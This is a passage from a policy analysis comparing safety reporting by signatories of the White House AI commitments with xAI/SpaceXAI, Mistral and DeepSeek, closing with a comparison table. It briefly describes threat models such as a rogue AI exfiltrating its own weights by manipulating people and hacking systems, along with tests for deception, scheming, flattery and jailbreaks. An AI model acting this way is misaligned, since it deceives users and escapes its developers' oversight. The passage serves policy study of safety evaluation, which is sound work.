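In July 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done about each commitment. Melissa Heikkilä's article, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, drew on replies from every company except Inflection and on comments from outside researchers. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the article found that companies had taken technical steps such as red-teaming and watermarking, and had invested in safety research. It found less evidence of progress on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and reporting publicly.

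The article was more positive about red-teaming than the study, where companies averaged 35%, mainly because the article covered fewer companies. The six that replied were the same six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, and they averaged 67% in the study. The article was less positive than the study about public reporting, probably because the study gave four of its seven reporting points for describing abilities, limitations and permitted or prohibited uses, which companies have business reasons to do anyway.

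Replies of this kind are weak evidence that the commitments caused the work they describe. A company asked how it has kept a promise has an incentive to list relevant work it would have done anyway. Companies may also interpret the promise generously. For example, Wang and colleagues disagreed with Meta's counting of publicly released documents towards the commitment to share information with other companies and governments. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained to Transformer that even when companies claim comprehensive red-teaming, outsiders don't know the results or exactly what the companies tested for.

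Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice-president of public policy, described a different effect, calling the commitments "a foundation" for the company's work with policymakers and governments. His account is believable and fits how often the companies cited the commitments at summits and in reports to governments, but he was describing policy discussions, not which tests Amazon ran.

### xAI's first model

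xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the most useful non-signatory to compare with the others, because it is American and its chatbot, Grok, competes directly with theirs. It launched Grok in November 2023, a little over three months after the first companies signed. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) gives scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, including a C on a Hungarian school-leaving exam. It includes no safety results. xAI wrote that it would "work towards developing reliable safeguards against catastrophic forms of malicious use", which implies that it did not yet consider its safeguards reliable.

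The model card for Grok-1 has five short entries. In the last, xAI wrote that early testers had evaluated a version of the model, "including adversarial testing". xAI did not say how many testers there were, what methods they used, which risks they looked for or what they found. The card does not mention CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or self-replication. Its main warnings are that the model can invent facts and that people should review its work.

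Anthropic and Google published far more about Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 within a few months of this, but signing is only one of many differences between them and xAI. xAI had developed Grok-1 in about four months, described its team as small, and had no product when the White House announced the first signatories. Grok-1 was also weaker. It scored 73% on the MMLU exam, well below GPT-4 and also below Claude 2 and PaLM 2, so the scope clause in the July text would not have covered it if xAI had signed. The September text would have covered Grok-1 because it was a clear improvement on xAI's earlier prototype.

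Inflection, which signed in July 2023, is a fairer comparison. It was also a small American developer, and in xAI's own table its first model scored 72.7% on MMLU, almost the same as Grok-1. By the end of 2024, Inflection had said that its safety team pressure-tested its models, that outside experts red-teamed them and that it was expanding its CBRN red-teaming. That is more than xAI said about Grok-1, but Wang and colleagues gave Inflection no credit for red-teaming or for publishing safety evaluations. One pair of companies is limited evidence, especially as the study judged Inflection partly on a later model. Still, this small signatory's published record looks more like xAI's than OpenAI's. Eleven of the 16 signatories got no credit for publishing evaluations of severe risks, so xAI's silence on CBRN in 2023 would not have been unusual even among signatories.

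### xAI's later reports

xAI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 but still released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety tests, as Fortune (2025) reported. The article pointed out that Musk had for years called AI an existential threat. xAI did not answer the magazine's questions about whether a system card existed.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, more than a month after the release. In it, xAI divided the behaviours it tests into three groups. "Abuse potential" covers problems such as vulnerability to jailbreaks, "concerning propensities" covers tendencies such as deceiving the user, and "dual-use capabilities" covers skills such as hacking. The company chose behaviours to measure by working backwards from possible disasters. A terrorist who wants help making chemical weapons would need a model with advanced scientific knowledge, for instance, while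 a rogue AI trying to copy its weights out of the company would need to manipulate people and hack systems.

This approach accounts for self-replication without a dedicated test. Like Meta, xAI treated self-replication as something a model could do only if it had other abilities that are easier to measure. The approach takes fewer resources than ARC's replication tasks and may give an earlier warning. However, it does not show whether a model can combine those abilities over a long task, which the early GPT-4 and Claude agents failed to do.

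xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) sets out the same three groups and focuses on two broad risks, malicious use and loss of control. It is dated 31 December 2025, the day before California's SB 53 took effect, which suggests that the law had more to do with this document than any voluntary promise did.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) follows the framework and has sections on CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. The White House list includes the first two but not harmful manipulation, which Google and Anthropic had already added to their own frameworks. By this point, reports from signatories and non-signatories could have nearly the same headings.

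The company now trades as SpaceXAI, and its reports have become much longer. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) lists four cyber tests, seven on biology and chemistry, and one of whether the model refuses requests about CBRN weapons. One of the seven is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge that Scale AI, a signatory, helped develop. Any developer can use published tests like this one, so a signatory's work can improve a non-signatory's reports.

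The Grok 4.6 card has no section on self-replication, bias or harmful manipulation, though it reports tests for honesty and for flattering users. The signatories OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon all list automated AI research as a danger to monitor, whereas SpaceXAI measured similar skills, such as speeding up the code that runs AI models, under the heading "R&D enablement" and presented the results as a benefit. The tests are much the same, but a company that regards the skill as a benefit has less reason to set a level at which it would withhold the model.

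SpaceXAI did better than several signatories in one respect. Unless stated otherwise, the results in its card come from the released version of the model, whereas outside testers had earlier versions of GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. SpaceXAI also corrected the card five days after the first edition, including results on hacking, self-harm and honesty, and published a list of the corrections. It released its next model in September, and *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes that model's safeguards as the company's "best-calibrated" so far.

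### Mistral and DeepSeek

Mistral, a French developer, and DeepSeek, a Chinese one, also did not sign the White House commitments. Neither is as close a comparison as xAI, because each is subject to a different government's rules. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and the EU's AI Act now applies to its models. DeepSeek was not among the 16 companies that signed at Seoul, but China has its own safety standard for generative AI services.

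Outside researchers used that standard to test DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models in early 2025. For *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025), researchers wrote 3,100 test cases in 31 subcategories, in both Chinese and English, then made a harder version by adding common jailbreaks. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) also follows the Chinese standard. It cites earlier tests that found serious weaknesses in R1, conducted by the safety company Enkrypt AI and by Cisco's Robust Intelligence with the University of Pennsylvania.

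Like Microsoft's red-teaming of Phi, these tests measure responses to harmful prompts, not dangerous capabilities. They do not show what DeepSeek itself tested before release, but they do show that a developer outside the White House commitments may still face an official list of risks. The Chinese list, like the White House list, has five main categories. However, the Chinese government wrote its list for companies offering AI services to the public, and its categories include discrimination and commercial violations.

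### The period when the comparison is cleanest

The best period in which to look for an effect of signing is July 2023 to May 2024, after the first companies had signed and before xAI and Mistral made similar promises at Seoul. Executive Order 14110 applied to American companies whether or not they had signed. During those ten months, Google and Anthropic published detailed dangerous capability evaluations and xAI published none. But Google and Anthropic also had more staff, stronger models and researchers who had helped write the May 2023 list of dangerous capabilities, and any of these could explain the difference.

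Since then, pledges and laws have overlapped too much to separate their effects. A company that tests for CBRN risks in 2026 may be following its own framework, the Seoul commitments, SB 53 or the EU's code of practice. The similar headings in recent reports from xAI and the signatories could result from these later rules, from developers copying one another, or both.

The table compares model reports from six signatories with two from xAI. "Tested" means the developer reported at least one test in that area, however limited. Tool use has the weakest coverage of the five areas. Most signatories also tested for at least one risk that the White House had not listed.

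| Developer and model | Biological, chemical and radiological | Cyber | System interaction and tool use | Self-replication | Societal risks | How the developer cited the commitments | Tests not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | Tested, biology only | Tested | Only as part of other tests | Tested | Tested | As a reason for publishing the card | Persuasion, AI research, scheming |
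| Google, Gemini 1.0 | Tested | Tested | Only as part of other tests | Tested | Tested | As a source of areas for outside testers | Nuclear, persuasion, situational awareness |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 | Tested, biology only | Tested | Only as part of other tests | Tested | Tested | As overlapping with its own policy | None among its catastrophic risk tests |
| Amazon, Nova | Tested | Tested | Not reported | Not reported | Tested | As a reason for outside red-teaming | Nuclear |
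| Meta, Llama 3 | Tested, except radiological | Tested | None found by Wang and colleagues | Not specifically tested, according to Meta | No bias results found by Wang and colleagues | As a source of cyber risk categories | Child safety |
| Microsoft, Phi-3 | Not reported | Responses to harmful requests only | Not reported | Not reported | Tested | Not in the model report; in a company report, for planned tests | Sexual content, violence |
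| xAI, Grok-1 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Did not sign | Adversarial testing on unnamed subjects |
| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.6 | Tested, with radiological only in refusal tests | Tested | No separate safety section | No section | No section on bias | Did not sign | AI research, honesty, flattery, self-harm, child safety |
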